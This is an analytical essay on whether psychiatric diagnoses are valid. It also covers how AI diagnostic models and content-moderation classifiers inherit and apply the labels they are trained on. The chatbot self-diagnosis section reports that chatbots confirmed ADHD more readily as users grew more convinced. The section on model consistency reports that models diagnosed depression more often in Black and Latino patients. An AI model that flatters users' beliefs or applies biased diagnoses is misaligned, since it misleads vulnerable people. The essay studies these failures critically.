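Some of this disagreement may be about which diagnoses to record rather than what is wrong with the patient. Regier and colleagues imagine someone who meets the criteria for PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol problems. One clinician records all four diagnoses, while another records only PTSD because it seems to account for everything. A rule about which diagnosis takes priority would remove this disagreement without telling anyone more about the patient. DSM-III had such rules, but later editions dropped many of them because the rules discarded useful clinical information.

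The trials for DSM-III had reported much higher agreement, with a κ of 0.72 overall and 0.81 for schizophrenia, but they were an easier test in some ways. For a third of the patients, both clinicians rated the same interview, so differences in what the patient told each clinician could not cause disagreement. Many diagnoses also had fewer than six patients. The low κ for major depression in 2013 probably reflects a harder test rather than worse criteria, since the criteria had not changed from the previous edition.

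The standard for acceptable agreement had also fallen. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, point out that in the 1970s Spitzer and Joseph Fleiss considered only a κ above 0.7 satisfactory. In the DSM-5 trials, a κ from 0.40 to 0.59 counted as "good". Only one of the 23 diagnoses with adequate data, major neurocognitive disorder, would have met the older standard.

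Clinicians agree more when they follow a fixed set of questions. In May 2026, Weiyi Xie and colleagues published a pooled analysis in *JAMA Network Open* of 46 studies of such interviews, with 8,146 participants. According to HealthDay's *Diagnostic Interviews May Not Be Reliable for Behavioral Health Diagnoses* (2026), κ between a first interview and a repeat averaged 0.69 when alcohol and drug problems were included and 0.65 for mental disorders alone. Among mental disorders, it ranged from 0.55 for nonaffective psychoses, the group that includes schizophrenia, to 0.74 for bipolar disorders. Results also differed widely between studies. This moderate agreement is weak evidence of validity, because two interviews with the same script are, in Campbell and Fiske's terms, measurements by nearly identical methods.

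Boberg and colleagues used written cases instead of interviews. They gave 1,038 doctors working in psychiatry in 19 countries two of nine cases each and asked them to choose diagnoses from a list of 30 disorders. Two doctors who read the same case chose the same diagnosis only about 55% of the time. Krippendorff's α, a statistic similar to κ that allows for many raters, was 0.48. Experienced doctors did not agree significantly more than beginners.

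One case was written to illustrate schizophrenia, but 41% of the doctors diagnosed obsessive-compulsive disorder and 37% schizophrenia. In another, 45% chose a personality disorder and 43% schizophrenia. An evaluation that used the doctors' most common answer as its reference label would mark the experts who designed these cases wrong on both. Boberg and colleagues do not treat the experts' diagnoses as definitive either. They also did not tell the doctors to apply the ICD-10 criteria systematically, so the study measures how doctors diagnose, not how well the criteria would work if everyone followed them.

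### How the categories came to look real

People took the categories too seriously despite this uneven agreement. Hyman saw this happen from 1996 to 2001, when he was director of the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), the main US government funder of research on mental illness. He calls it reification, which means treating a category made for convenience as if it existed independently. Most researchers would have told him that the DSM was provisional, but their work depended on using it.

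Grant reviewers and journals almost always required DSM criteria. Insurers used the diagnoses to decide which treatment to pay for, and students memorised them for examinations. The US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, took the manual as the profession's consensus on which conditions a drug could treat. Each of these groups could reasonably use the categories because everyone else did, without having to believe that they were real diseases.

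This arrangement could delay treatment for problems that the DSM left out. Much of the lasting disability in schizophrenia comes from difficulties with memory and thinking, which the existing drugs barely helped. Because the DSM criteria did not mention these difficulties, the FDA held that it could not, on its own, accept them as a target for new drugs. The NIMH, the FDA, universities and drug companies had to hold a series of meetings before companies had a route to approval.

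Reification also made the categories harder to test. Hyman found that many teams searching for genes had collected only enough information to assign each patient a DSM diagnosis. If a gene affected sleep and concentration across several diagnoses, these teams could not have detected it from their data. They would have read a negative result as a failure to find the gene for a disorder, when the problem might have been how the manual grouped patients. Hyman concedes that the genetic methods of the 1990s were also inadequate, so we can't tell how much the categories slowed progress.

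He does not think the major diagnoses are inventions. Researchers have found similar patterns of schizophrenia, autism and bipolar disorder in different countries, and these conditions run in families. The brother or sister of someone with schizophrenia has about a 9% risk of developing it, compared with 1% in the general population. He objects that people came to treat provisional boundaries around these illnesses as discoveries.

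Thomas Insel, Hyman's successor at the NIMH, made a similar complaint a few weeks before DSM-5 appeared in 2013. In a statement that The Health Care Blog reposted as *Transforming Diagnosis*, he called reliability the manual's strength and lack of validity its weakness. He compared diagnosing mental disorders by clusters of symptoms to classifying other illnesses by the type of chest pain or fever. He announced that the NIMH would move its research away from DSM categories, so that a trial might, for example, recruit everyone at a mood clinic instead of only those who met the criteria for major depression.

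Insel's alternative, the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), would organise research around functions such as cognition and responses to threat, and draw on genetics and brain imaging as well as symptoms. He admitted that nobody yet had the data to build a diagnostic system this way. He also overstated the DSM's reliability when he wrote that each edition had "ensured that clinicians use the same terms in the same ways". In that year's field trials, a second clinician would have confirmed only about half the diagnoses of major depression.

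### Whether a useful diagnosis also has to be valid

In defense of the DSM, Nemeroff and Weinberger argued that DSM-III was never meant to establish that its diagnoses were valid diseases, and that the categories still help doctors choose treatments. For example, lithium is nearly curative for many people with bipolar disorder but does not work as an antipsychotic. Stimulants help most people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) but tend to make psychosis worse. Nemeroff and Weinberger doubted that grouping patients by brain function would guide treatment better. People with ADHD and people with psychosis can show similar abnormalities in the frontal lobes, so a system that grouped them together might recommend stimulants for both.

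The psychiatrists Robert Kendell and Assen Jablensky had allowed for this defence in 2003 by distinguishing validity from utility. *Psychiatric Diagnosis and the Endgame of Validity* reports that they held utility to be a matter of degree and partly dependent on context. A diagnosis might predict how an illness will develop without marking a separate disease. Solomon goes further and proposes "utilitators", which would include the traditional validators and every other way a diagnosis can be useful. She wants the committees that revise the DSM to give explicit weight to clinical usefulness and avoiding harm. Ronald Pies, a psychiatrist who commented on the essay, prefers to call a set of criteria "instrumentally valid" to the extent that it achieves a particular aim. He thinks the fundamental aim of medicine is to reduce certain kinds of suffering and incapacity.

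Ghaemi and Ruffalo reply that people can find a false idea useful. They point out that psychiatrists found it useful for much of the twentieth century to regard homosexuality as a mental illness. This is a serious objection to any account that lets psychiatrists decide what is useful. It is weaker against Solomon or Pies, who could reject that diagnosis because it harmed the people who received it. But they would need some way to decide whose benefits and harms count, and they could not get one from evidence about symptoms or genes.

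The two sides also disagree less than their vocabulary suggests. A diagnosis can't help a doctor predict the course of an illness or choose a drug unless it carries real information about patients. In 1980 the psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler added response to treatment to the list of validators, so the lithium example is partly evidence of validity by the older tests. But response to treatment supports some diagnoses much better than others. Nemeroff and Weinberger acknowledge that many psychiatric drugs work across several diagnoses, and a drug that works for all of them gives no reason to keep them separate.

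### The next DSM and the choice of a standard

In 2026 a committee of the American Psychiatric Association set out plans for the next DSM. In *Future DSM Plans Overlook Core Problem of Validity* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), Ghaemi and Ruffalo say the committee proposed to revise the manual's structure and pay more attention to biological markers, patients' circumstances and their quality of life. They object that the plans leave open whether the diagnoses are real. Ruffalo would rank the diagnoses by how much evidence supports them. Ghaemi would replace the manual with research criteria based on symptoms, genetics, the course of illness and biological markers. They also suggest abolishing the DSM, since doctors could use textbooks and insurers could use the World Health Organization's codes.

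Ghaemi and Ruffalo's central charge is that about 95% of DSM-III's diagnoses were invalid, because the earlier research criteria had identified only 14 valid ones. But a diagnosis that has not been validated is not necessarily invalid. If nobody has studied whether a disorder runs in families or takes a typical course, we do not yet know whether the diagnosis is valid. The committee's interest in biological markers could also lead to evidence of validity, since markers are on Ghaemi and Ruffalo's own list. But as Insel warned, researchers who judge a marker by whether it matches a DSM diagnosis will reject one that doesn't match, even when the diagnosis is at fault.

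Ghaemi and Ruffalo count schizophrenia among the few diagnoses with good evidence behind them, yet doctors often disagree about it, as the written cases showed. A category can be well founded even when doctors apply it badly, and better training or clearer criteria might help in that case. These remedies would do little for a category that doctors applied consistently but that grouped unrelated problems together. Regier and colleagues give the example of fever, which clinicians can measure reliably although it does not identify a single disease.

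Even with plenty of evidence, psychiatrists would have to decide which kind counts most. Robins and Guze expected their tests to converge. Kendler listed eight validators in 1980, and the DSM's steering committee now lists 11, but they sometimes conflict. For schizotypal personality disorder, a condition related to schizophrenia, family studies support a narrower definition than the symptoms do. Psychiatrists have no accepted method for weighing one against the other. By 1990 Kendler had concluded that committees should settle such cases by openly discussing their values.

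Researchers who want to replace the DSM have added more standards of validity. Zautra, in *Psychiatry's New Validity Crisis* (2024), compares RDoC with two other programmes. The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology, or HiTOP, groups symptoms that statistically tend to occur together. The network approach, which Fried favours, studies how symptoms cause one another. Depression might do well by one of these standards and badly by another. For example, a network of symptoms that keep each other going could be real and treatable even without a single underlying fault in the brain. A researcher looking for that fault would conclude that the diagnosis had failed, even though the network approach doesn't require one.

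Zautra recommends letting the programmes develop separately and, for now, comparing them by their usefulness, such as how well they predict the course of an illness or the response to treatment. That would give them a common test, but only for the purposes chosen. People's purposes can differ, as Hyman's discussion of pathological gambling shows. Gamblers might welcome the diagnosis because it gives them access to treatment and makes others less likely to blame them. An insurer might resist it to avoid paying for treatment, and a prosecutor because it seems to excuse a crime. A study of how well the diagnosis predicts relapse would not settle their disagreement.

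## AI systems that reproduce psychiatric diagnoses

Developers usually train and test AI systems for diagnosing depression on diagnoses made by clinicians using the DSM or the World Health Organization's ICD. A system's accuracy is then the share of cases in which it matches the clinicians' answer. High accuracy shows that the system can reproduce the diagnosis, but van Oosterzee (2024) argued in *AI and mental health* that it is no evidence that the diagnosis is valid.

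### The inherited-labels argument

Van Oosterzee's argument concerns supervised learning, in which developers give a program many labelled cases and adjust it until its answers match the labels. In one study that she discusses, a model learned from the brain scans of healthy people and of people whom psychiatrists had diagnosed with major depression. It told the two groups apart with an accuracy of 79–83%. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

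1. Supervised learning rewards a model for reproducing the labels that experts gave.
2. In psychiatry these labels are DSM diagnoses, which group dissimilar patients together and predict little about how an illness will develop or which treatment will help.
3. A successful model therefore gives patients the diagnosis that a psychiatrist would have given them, and it predicts no more when it comes from a machine.
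4. Developers measure accuracy against the same kind of labels, so accuracy cannot reveal a fault that the labels share.
5. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the category is valid.

The fourth step implies that a model could be less accurate because it detected something real. Suppose 100 people have a diagnosis of depression and 100 do not, and an undiscovered brain process is at work in 60 of the first group and 10 of the second. A model that detected this process perfectly would match the psychiatrists' labels for 60 + 90 = 150 of the 200 people, an accuracy of 75%. Another model that had only learned the psychiatrists' habits might reach 95%, and developers would prefer it. They could not label people by the brain process until someone had discovered it, yet Van Oosterzee argues that they would need such labels to find out that the first model had detected an illness.

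She is right about accuracy, but lacking a second set of labels is less of an obstacle than she suggests. Cronbach and Meehl devised construct validation for this situation. Researchers could follow the 200 people for five years and see whether the 70 whom the first model flagged had more relapses, or did better on a particular drug, than the 100 with the diagnosis. Such a difference could give the model's category some support, but that support would come from the follow-up, not the accuracy score.

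### Whether a model can do better than its teachers

Van Oosterzee also makes a stronger claim, that a model's DSM classification "can never be more valid or predictive than the clinician's judgement". Research from the 1970s counts against this. Psychologists had fitted simple equations to clinicians' judgments, and Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) examined when such an equation would predict better than the clinician it came from. Dawes's *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972) reported that such equations had outperformed human judges. One explanation is that clinicians weigh the same signs differently from one day to the next, while the equation applies their usual weighting every time.

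A model that learns from many people can outperform all of them. *Transcendence* (Zhang et al., 2024) showed this with a model trained on chess games by players below a certain skill level. At a low temperature, the model picks the move that most of those players would have chosen, which works like a majority vote and cancels out individual blunders. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) points out that this depends on the players' errors being uncorrelated.

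Psychiatric diagnosis has plenty of individual error to cancel. Van Oosterzee describes agreement between clinicians as relatively high, but κ for major depression was only 0.28 in the DSM-5 field trials. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result of classical test theory, gives the reliability of an average of k raters whose random errors are independent:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

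Here r is the reliability of one rater. With r = 0.28 and ten clinicians, the result is 2.8 / 3.52, or about 0.80. This raises the ceiling on the correlation with any other measure from √0.28, or 0.53, to √0.80, or 0.89. A model that had learned the average judgment of ten clinicians could therefore predict an outcome such as relapse much better than one clinician's diagnosis does, if what clinicians call major depression is related to relapse.

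Averaging does not remove the errors that clinicians share. If ten clinicians all learned from the DSM to count insomnia and oversleeping as the same symptom, their averaged judgment will too. Van Oosterzee accepts that developers can reduce noise in the labels by averaging several physicians' judgments or by checking each diagnosis after three months, but says that nobody can "clean" low validity. Her claim therefore needs a small amendment to say that a model can apply a diagnosis better than any one clinician without making the diagnosis more valid.

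Developers can avoid relying on diagnostic labels by training models to predict outcomes instead. Dawes reported that equations fitted directly to outcomes beat human judges. Van Oosterzee recommends this approach and gives two examples. One model predicts suicide risk from Facebook posts, and researchers could check its predictions against later suicide attempts. Another uses genetic information to choose an antidepressant. Neither model depends on depression being a single disease, because neither is designed to reproduce that label.

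### Ten models and 108 clinicians

*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) compared ten language models with 108 clinicians, most of them early in their careers, from three German hospitals. The researchers filmed three interviews in which a trained performer played a patient with depression, mania or schizophrenia. The clinicians watched the videos, while the models read transcripts. Both marked each of 100 symptoms as absent, present or not assessable, following the AMDP, a checklist widely used in German-speaking countries.

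GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with an accuracy of 0.72. The clinicians averaged 0.68, and GPT-5.1 scored at the 64th percentile of the group. GPT-5.1 was slightly ahead of the clinicians in all three interviews, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correcting for three comparisons. Lenz and colleagues also warn that choosing the best of ten models and several settings inflates the winner's score. However, the models had less information than the clinicians. Nine of the symptoms, such as restlessness, have to be seen, and GPT-5.1 got all nine wrong in the schizophrenia interview.

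An accuracy of 0.72 means that the model agreed with a panel of three senior psychiatrists on 72% of the items. The three had contributed to the checklist's manual and trained others to use it. They rated each video separately and then discussed it until they were unanimous, which took about three hours per video. Their consensus is a good standard for judging whether someone has applied the manual as its authors intended. It can't be checked against a real illness, because the patient was played by a performer who wasn't ill.

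Rating symptoms is also a different task from making a diagnosis. Someone can mark low mood, guilt and poor sleep as present without claiming that they belong to one disorder, or that a diagnosis should require five symptoms rather than four. The benchmark therefore avoids part of van Oosterzee's objection. Researchers could use accurate symptom ratings to test the DSM's groupings against others, but the ratings alone don't support one grouping over another.

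The model might still help clinicians apply the checklist. Lenz and colleagues simulated pairs of clinicians and looked at the items on which each pair disagreed. In the depression interview, GPT-5.1's rating matched the panel's on 69% of these items, while picking one of the two clinicians' ratings at random matched it on 42%.

### What counts as the right diagnosis

*Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested three older models on diagnosis, using the records of 9,923 inpatients from six psychiatric centres in China. The reference was the diagnosis at discharge, which a senior physician had confirmed. GPT-4.0 matched it exactly in 71.7% of cases, GLM-4-Plus in 69.3% and GPT-3.5 in 68.8%.

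The models were given psychiatrists' admission notes with the name of the admission diagnosis removed. These psychiatrists had already decided which complaints to record and how to describe them. Some notes mentioned lithium or clozapine, which are strong clues to particular diagnoses. Sun and colleagues checked a sample of cases and found no clues that consistently revealed the diagnosis, but they concede that drug names may have raised the scores. The 71.7% therefore measures how well a model can predict one psychiatrist's diagnosis from another's account of the patient. Without a human comparison, we can't tell whether the admitting psychiatrists would have predicted it more accurately.

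Such tests tend to leave out the patients whose diagnosis is most in doubt. Sun and colleagues excluded 2,896 records that were incomplete or had unclear diagnoses. The benchmark of 712 hospital records introduced in *MentalSeek-Dx* (2026) excludes ambiguous conclusions and patients with more than one disorder. These exclusions are understandable, because an answer can't be marked without a reference label, but they probably make the models look more accurate than they would be in an ordinary clinic. Two annotators who diagnosed the cases in *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) disagreed more often about the specific disorder than about its broad family, and a benchmark that keeps only clear cases will contain few such disagreements.

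*MentalBench* (2026) uses the DSM as its standard. Psychiatrists encoded the criteria for 23 disorders, and the developers generated 24,750 fictional cases from them. Leading models knew the criteria well, but their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy when disorders had overlapping symptoms. Because the right answers follow from the DSM's rules, the benchmark can test whether a model applies the manual correctly, but not whether the manual is right.

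There is little evidence from clinical practice. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies, 29 of them on screening and diagnosis. Thirty-seven of the 66 used written cases or simulations, and only seven collected new data as events unfolded. In a pooled analysis, GPT-4 detected 83% of the people who had a condition according to the reference labels, but the predicted range for a new study was 2% to 100%.

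### How consistent the models are

AI systems do not always label patients consistently, although we have assumed so far that they do. McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, tested ten models from five developers on 1,152 short fictional cases. Half described clear anorexia, and the models diagnosed anorexia in almost all of them. The other half were deliberately ambiguous, with signs that could also suggest depression. On these, agreement among the models was 0.41, measured by Fleiss' κ, a version of κ for more than two raters. For pairs of models, κ ranged from 0.01 to 0.84.

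The lowest figure was for two models from the same company, Mistral. Anthropic's models also differed, with Claude 3 Haiku diagnosing anorexia in 45.6% of the ambiguous cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 12.9%. Yet when McCalla and colleagues reran some of the cases on eight of the models at a slightly different temperature, the models repeated their earlier diagnoses 97.5% of the time. A patient with unclear symptoms could therefore get the same answer repeatedly from one product and a different answer from another, much as a diagnosis once depended on where the psychiatrist had trained. All ten models are now old, and newer ones may agree more. Some of the disagreement may also be reasonable, since the ambiguous cases allowed more than one diagnosis.

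Differences by ethnicity are harder to defend. McCalla and colleagues changed details such as the patient's ethnicity while keeping the clinical description the same. In the ambiguous cases, the models diagnosed depression in 24.8% of White patients, 62% of Black patients and 71% of Latino patients. The DSM's criteria for depression and anorexia don't mention ethnicity, so they don't justify the gap. All ten models diagnosed depression more often in Black patients than in White ones, so the error is systematic and a second opinion from another model would be unlikely to correct it.

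Small choices in how developers set up a model can matter as much as which model they use. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Baihan Lin, 2026) combined 11 small open models with different instructions, answer formats and scoring rules to make 880 "raters", which each scored the same 189 interviews for depression. Lin compared the scores with the participants' answers to a self-report questionnaire, which is a screening test and not a diagnosis. The choice of model accounted for 30.0% of the variation in scores, while stable differences between participants accounted for only 10.5%.

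Two of the models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, were almost equally good at ranking people who screened positive above people who did not. But out of 100 people like those in the study, Qwen would flag 24 and Mistral would flag 80. Even reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", typically changed the share of people flagged by 21 percentage points.

Of the 880 raters, 660 scored eight symptoms separately. These raters looked reliable by a common measure, internal consistency, which is how well the eight scores fit together. It was typically 0.91, but it had almost no relation to how well a rater matched the questionnaire. Baihan Lin used the questionnaire scores of 40 participants to reset each rater's cutoff. Among raters that ranked people reasonably well, this cut the average disagreement between two raters from 40% of participants to 20%. The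 remaining disagreement was mostly about which people to flag, which a new cutoff cannot fix. Larger models ranked people better, so the best current models may do better on this too, but the study did not include them.

### Chatbots and self-diagnosis

People also ask chatbots about their own mental health without seeing a clinician. In *The future of psychiatric diagnosis and self-understanding*, Veldmeijer, Frances and van Os (2026) worry that this will spread diagnostic labels to people who don't need them. Allen Frances led the work on the DSM's fourth edition and has since become a prominent critic of overdiagnosis.

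Veldmeijer and colleagues argue that people look for explanations of their difficulties, and that chatbots tend to give users the answers they want. Someone who suspects a disorder may therefore get what looks like personal confirmation. They may come to see the diagnosis as a thing they have, or even as part of who they are, which is the reification Hyman described among researchers. More people would then seek professional help for everyday problems, although care is already scarce. Veldmeijer and colleagues would prefer clinicians to treat a diagnosis as tentative, "written in pencil", and to work it out with the patient.

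This opinion piece does not measure how often any of these things happen. It also gives little weight to people with a serious disorder who might seek help sooner because a chatbot recognised their symptoms.

*When conviction outpaces evidence* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested one step of the argument. The researchers wrote 24 scenarios in which an adult wonders whether they have ADHD and gave them to ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot. Each scenario had two versions that began with the same message. In one, the user then gave clinically useful information, such as whether the problem began in childhood. In the other, the user reported a positive online screening test, identified with ADHD content online and grew increasingly certain, finally asking the chatbot to confirm the diagnosis.

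The chatbots expressed more certainty than the evidence supported in 9.6% of responses in the first version and 22.2% in the second. By the final message, the rates were 11.8% and 38.2%. The gap between the versions was already wide one message earlier, before the user asked for confirmation. When users gave useful clinical information, the chatbots' answers generally changed in the right direction.

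This supports the claim that a user's conviction can influence a chatbot's answer, although the two versions differed in other ways. For example, the messages from the increasingly certain users were longer and mentioned ADHD more often. The scenarios were also invented, so we can't tell from the study whether real users adopt the label or seek treatment. To measure that, researchers would have to follow people who use chatbots in this way and compare them with similar people who don't.

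*Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* also found models treating ordinary experiences as symptoms. It tested 11 open models on transcripts of research interviews. The best classifier, Llama 3.3 70B, identified 93% of the cases that researchers had rated as high risk, but it also flagged 42% of the others.

### Finding better categories

A more hopeful view is that AI could help replace the DSM's categories instead of copying them. *Psychiatry in the age of AI* (Zheng and Zhang, 2025) describes how researchers can give a program brain scans, genetic data, test results and symptom ratings and let it look for subtypes, or groups of similar patients. The inherited-labels argument doesn't directly apply when the program never sees a diagnosis. Zheng and Zhang cite evidence that some of these subtypes differ in the course of the illness and in response to treatment,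 but they acknowledge that the subtypes often fail to reappear in other samples of patients and that their clinical meaning is unclear.

But much of the work with biological data still predicts existing diagnoses. Morgado (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, cites a pooled analysis of 176 studies in which models identified major depression from biological and psychological markers with an accuracy of 0.825. This accuracy measures agreement with the diagnosis, so van Oosterzee's objection fully applies. Morgado also cites a review of brain-imaging models that rated 83.1% of them at high risk of bias and none as ready for clinical use.

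In another of Morgado's examples, models trained to detect eating disorders could also pick out people with alcohol problems or depression. The models may have detected a vulnerability that these disorders share, which would be a real discovery across the DSM's boundaries, or they may have detected something less specific, such as being unwell. To tell which, researchers would need discriminant evidence, such as results from testing the models on people with an unrelated long-term illness.

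Some researchers use broad dimensions instead of categories. Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) asked 108 people to record audio diaries of about a minute a day for two weeks and used six language models to score the diaries for a wide range of psychological problems (*Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*). Scoring by dimension avoids the DSM's cutoffs, but van Oosterzee points out that dimensions such as HiTOP's are constructs too, and a model trained on them will have the same difficulty with reference labels.

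To show that a new subtype is better than a DSM diagnosis, researchers would first have to find it again in patients from other hospitals, without adjusting the method to fit them. They would need this check because many clustering programs will divide any set of patients into groups, even if the patients differ only by degree. The subtype would also have to predict something that the old diagnosis and simple facts such as age and severity do not. Recruiting patients across several diagnoses, as Insel proposed, would help.

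The strongest evidence for a subtype would come from treatment. Zheng and Zhang describe a study that used brain activity to predict how patients with depression would respond to the antidepressant sertraline. On average, its predictions accounted for about 24% of the variation in response to sertraline and 20% in response to a placebo. This is promising, but a patient who would improve on either doesn't need the drug. A useful subtype would identify patients who do better on one treatment than on another. Researchers could test this by assigning patients to subtypes before randomizing their treatment.

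They would still have to decide which outcomes matter. The subtypes that best predict who will leave hospital soonest may not best predict who will be able to return to work.

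## Content moderation labels: toxicity, hate speech and harassment

Online platforms each write their own rules about what people may post, whereas psychiatrists share a couple of manuals. An AI system that labels posts as toxic or hateful applies either a platform's rules or a definition that a researcher wrote for some other purpose. Platforms use the labels to decide which posts to hide or remove. AI developers use them to filter the text that language models learn from and to test what the finished models write.

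### How a moderation label is made

Someone first writes a policy, which may be one sentence or thousands of words long. Several human raters usually apply it to each post in a sample, and the majority's answer becomes the reference label. Developers then train a model on these labels, or give a general language model the policy as instructions and check its answers against the labels. If the model produces a score, someone also has to choose the cutoff above which a post counts as breaking the rules.

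The most widely used label of this kind is the toxicity score from Perspective API, a free service run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and it will close on 31 December 2026. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out a mismatch between Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity and its instructions to raters. By the public definition, a toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is also likely to make people leave a discussion. The instructions let raters call a comment toxic if it met either condition. A rude joke that is unlikely to make anyone leave isn't toxic by the public definition, but raters who followed their instructions would all mark it toxic, and a model trained on their labels would learn to do the same.

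Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change. When researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. Studies from different years could therefore use the word "toxic" with the same cutoff but measure different things.

Researchers still make new labels in much the same way. For *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), three people with experience in the field applied Perspective's public definition to online posts, with an added rule that criticism of AI companies is not toxic unless it becomes rude or insulting. Cohen's κ between pairs of raters ranged from 0.60 to 0.83. Such a rule can raise agreement by deciding a class of cases in advance. It also assumes that harsh criticism is acceptable as long as it is polite, and some people would disagree.

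A majority vote hides how close the decision was. If all five raters call one comment toxic and only three call another toxic, both comments get the same label, unless the researchers use a method that records the split. Close votes are common even for simple sentences. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) gives the example of "I don't like you", which some raters call toxic and others don't.

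A model can follow its policy even if the policy fails to capture the harm it names, as in Wallach and colleagues' example of demeaning text. Evidence about the harm has to come from outside the policy, for instance from how the posts affect readers. Some of this evidence is unfavourable to Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic content from people's feeds led them to spend less time on social media, which suggests that such content holds some readers' attention instead of driving them away.

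### The case for consistency

In 2010, about a dozen Facebook employees were deleting posts by hand with the help of a one-page checklist. According to Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?*, one of them, Dave Willner, began drafting fuller standards, which grew to hundreds of pages enforced by thousands of moderators. Most worked for outside contractors, and Willner thinks poor pay, inadequate training and traumatic material made them ineffective. The policies are still long. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's policy and 26,298 in Meta's. Nobody can keep 26,000 words in mind while judging one post after another, and if two moderators remember different parts of the policy and treat the same post differently, users have good reason to complain.

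OpenAI proposed a remedy in *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023). Experts would write a policy and label a few examples. GPT-4 would read the policy and label the same examples without seeing the experts' labels. Where the labels differed, the experts would ask GPT-4 to explain its labels, clarify the policy and try again. OpenAI said that this would produce more consistent labels and cut the time needed to change a policy from months to hours. In its own tests, GPT-4 did about as well as lightly trained moderators and worse than experienced ones. GPT-4 is now long out of date, but others have developed the method further.

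Majumdar and colleagues tested newer models on posts from Bluesky. Members of the research team first labelled the posts by hand, with a κ of 0.81 between the first two raters. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, Gemini 3.5 flagged 67% of the posts that the team considered harmful, while Bluesky's own system flagged 12%. However, 45% of the posts that Gemini flagged were safe in the team's judgment, while Bluesky's system flagged no safe posts. Detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged, compared with short descriptions of each label, and brought it closer to the human rate.

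*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) makes the strongest case for long definitions. Berlin and Swanda, who work at Cisco, write a separate document, or "constitution", for each category. The one for harassment has more than 300 lines. It requires a real target, hostile personal intent, and behaviour such as a threat or a sustained campaign, and it includes exclusions, worked examples and rulings on hard cases. Models from different companies apply the constitution to the same conversations. When the models disagree, an AI system traces the disagreement to a particular passage and drafts an amendment, which a person accepts, changes or rejects.

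Berlin and Swanda tested whether models apply these documents more consistently than people do. They had human annotators and three models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, use the same documents to label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a published set of harmful requests for testing AI systems. The table shows how often three raters were not unanimous about whether the user intended each kind of harm.

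| Category | Three people, per 1,000 conversations | Three models, per 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

A second test compared long and short definitions on ordinary conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-5.4 Mini and Opus 4.6 disagreed about the user's intent in 22.9 conversations per 1,000 when given a one-paragraph definition of harassment, and in 0.4 when given the full document. This 57-fold drop was the largest improvement. For non-violent crime, for example, disagreement between Gemini 3.1 and Opus 4.6 fell from 6.2 to 1.4 per 1,000.

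These figures are not corrected for chance, and harassment makes up only 0.88% of conversations in the traffic Berlin and Swanda used for weighting. Under the harassment document, models should also flag a conversation only when every required element is unambiguously present, so some of the improvement may come from flagging fewer conversations. That could still be progress if the models had been flagging the wrong ones. Berlin and Swanda attribute the improvement to explicit exclusions, such as fiction with no real target and insults aimed at the AI itself. Most people would probably accept both exclusions.

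### The same conversations under different definitions

Berlin and Swanda also gave one model, GPT-5.4, six definitions of each category. Four came from the published lists of OpenAI, Meta's Llama Guard 3, the industry benchmark AILuminate, and AEGIS. Berlin and Swanda wrote the other two, one a paragraph and the other a long document. For non-violent crime, switching from one definition to another changed the labels of 82 to 230 of the 392 conversations (20.9% to 58.7%), depending on which two definitions were compared.

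By comparison, when the three models read the same document, they failed to agree unanimously about intent on 84 conversations per 1,000, so no two of them can have disagreed more often than that. The choice of definition therefore affected the labels much more than the choice of model did. A company could apply any of these definitions very consistently and get very different results from a competitor that applied another just as consistently.

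The wording of the definitions explains some of this. AEGIS covers content that encourages people to use regulated substances, and it names alcohol and tobacco. Llama Guard 3's definition requires a crime. If both are read literally, only AEGIS would cover a message urging a friend to have a glass of wine. Two models could label this message differently and each be following its own instructions correctly.

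The definitions of hate speech differed much less, on 3 to 20 conversations per 1,000. Berlin and Swanda suggest this may be because most of them centre on attacks against protected groups. But HarmBench has no hate speech category, so its conversations may have included few borderline cases.

About 100 of the 392 conversations resembled the question "How can I download a copyrighted movie for free?" Three of the four human annotators did not flag these as non-violent crime, although the document they were using lists piracy. Three annotators failed to agree on 118 conversations in that category, so this issue may account for most of the human disagreement.

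Berlin and Swanda treat this as a mistake by annotators who followed their intuition instead of the policy. The annotators did depart from the policy, but if three out of four people who have read a definition of non-violent crime still don't think it should include downloading a film, that is some evidence that the definition is too broad. A model that flags every such question follows the policy better, but its owner no longer gets the annotators' disagreement as a warning that the policy might be wrong.

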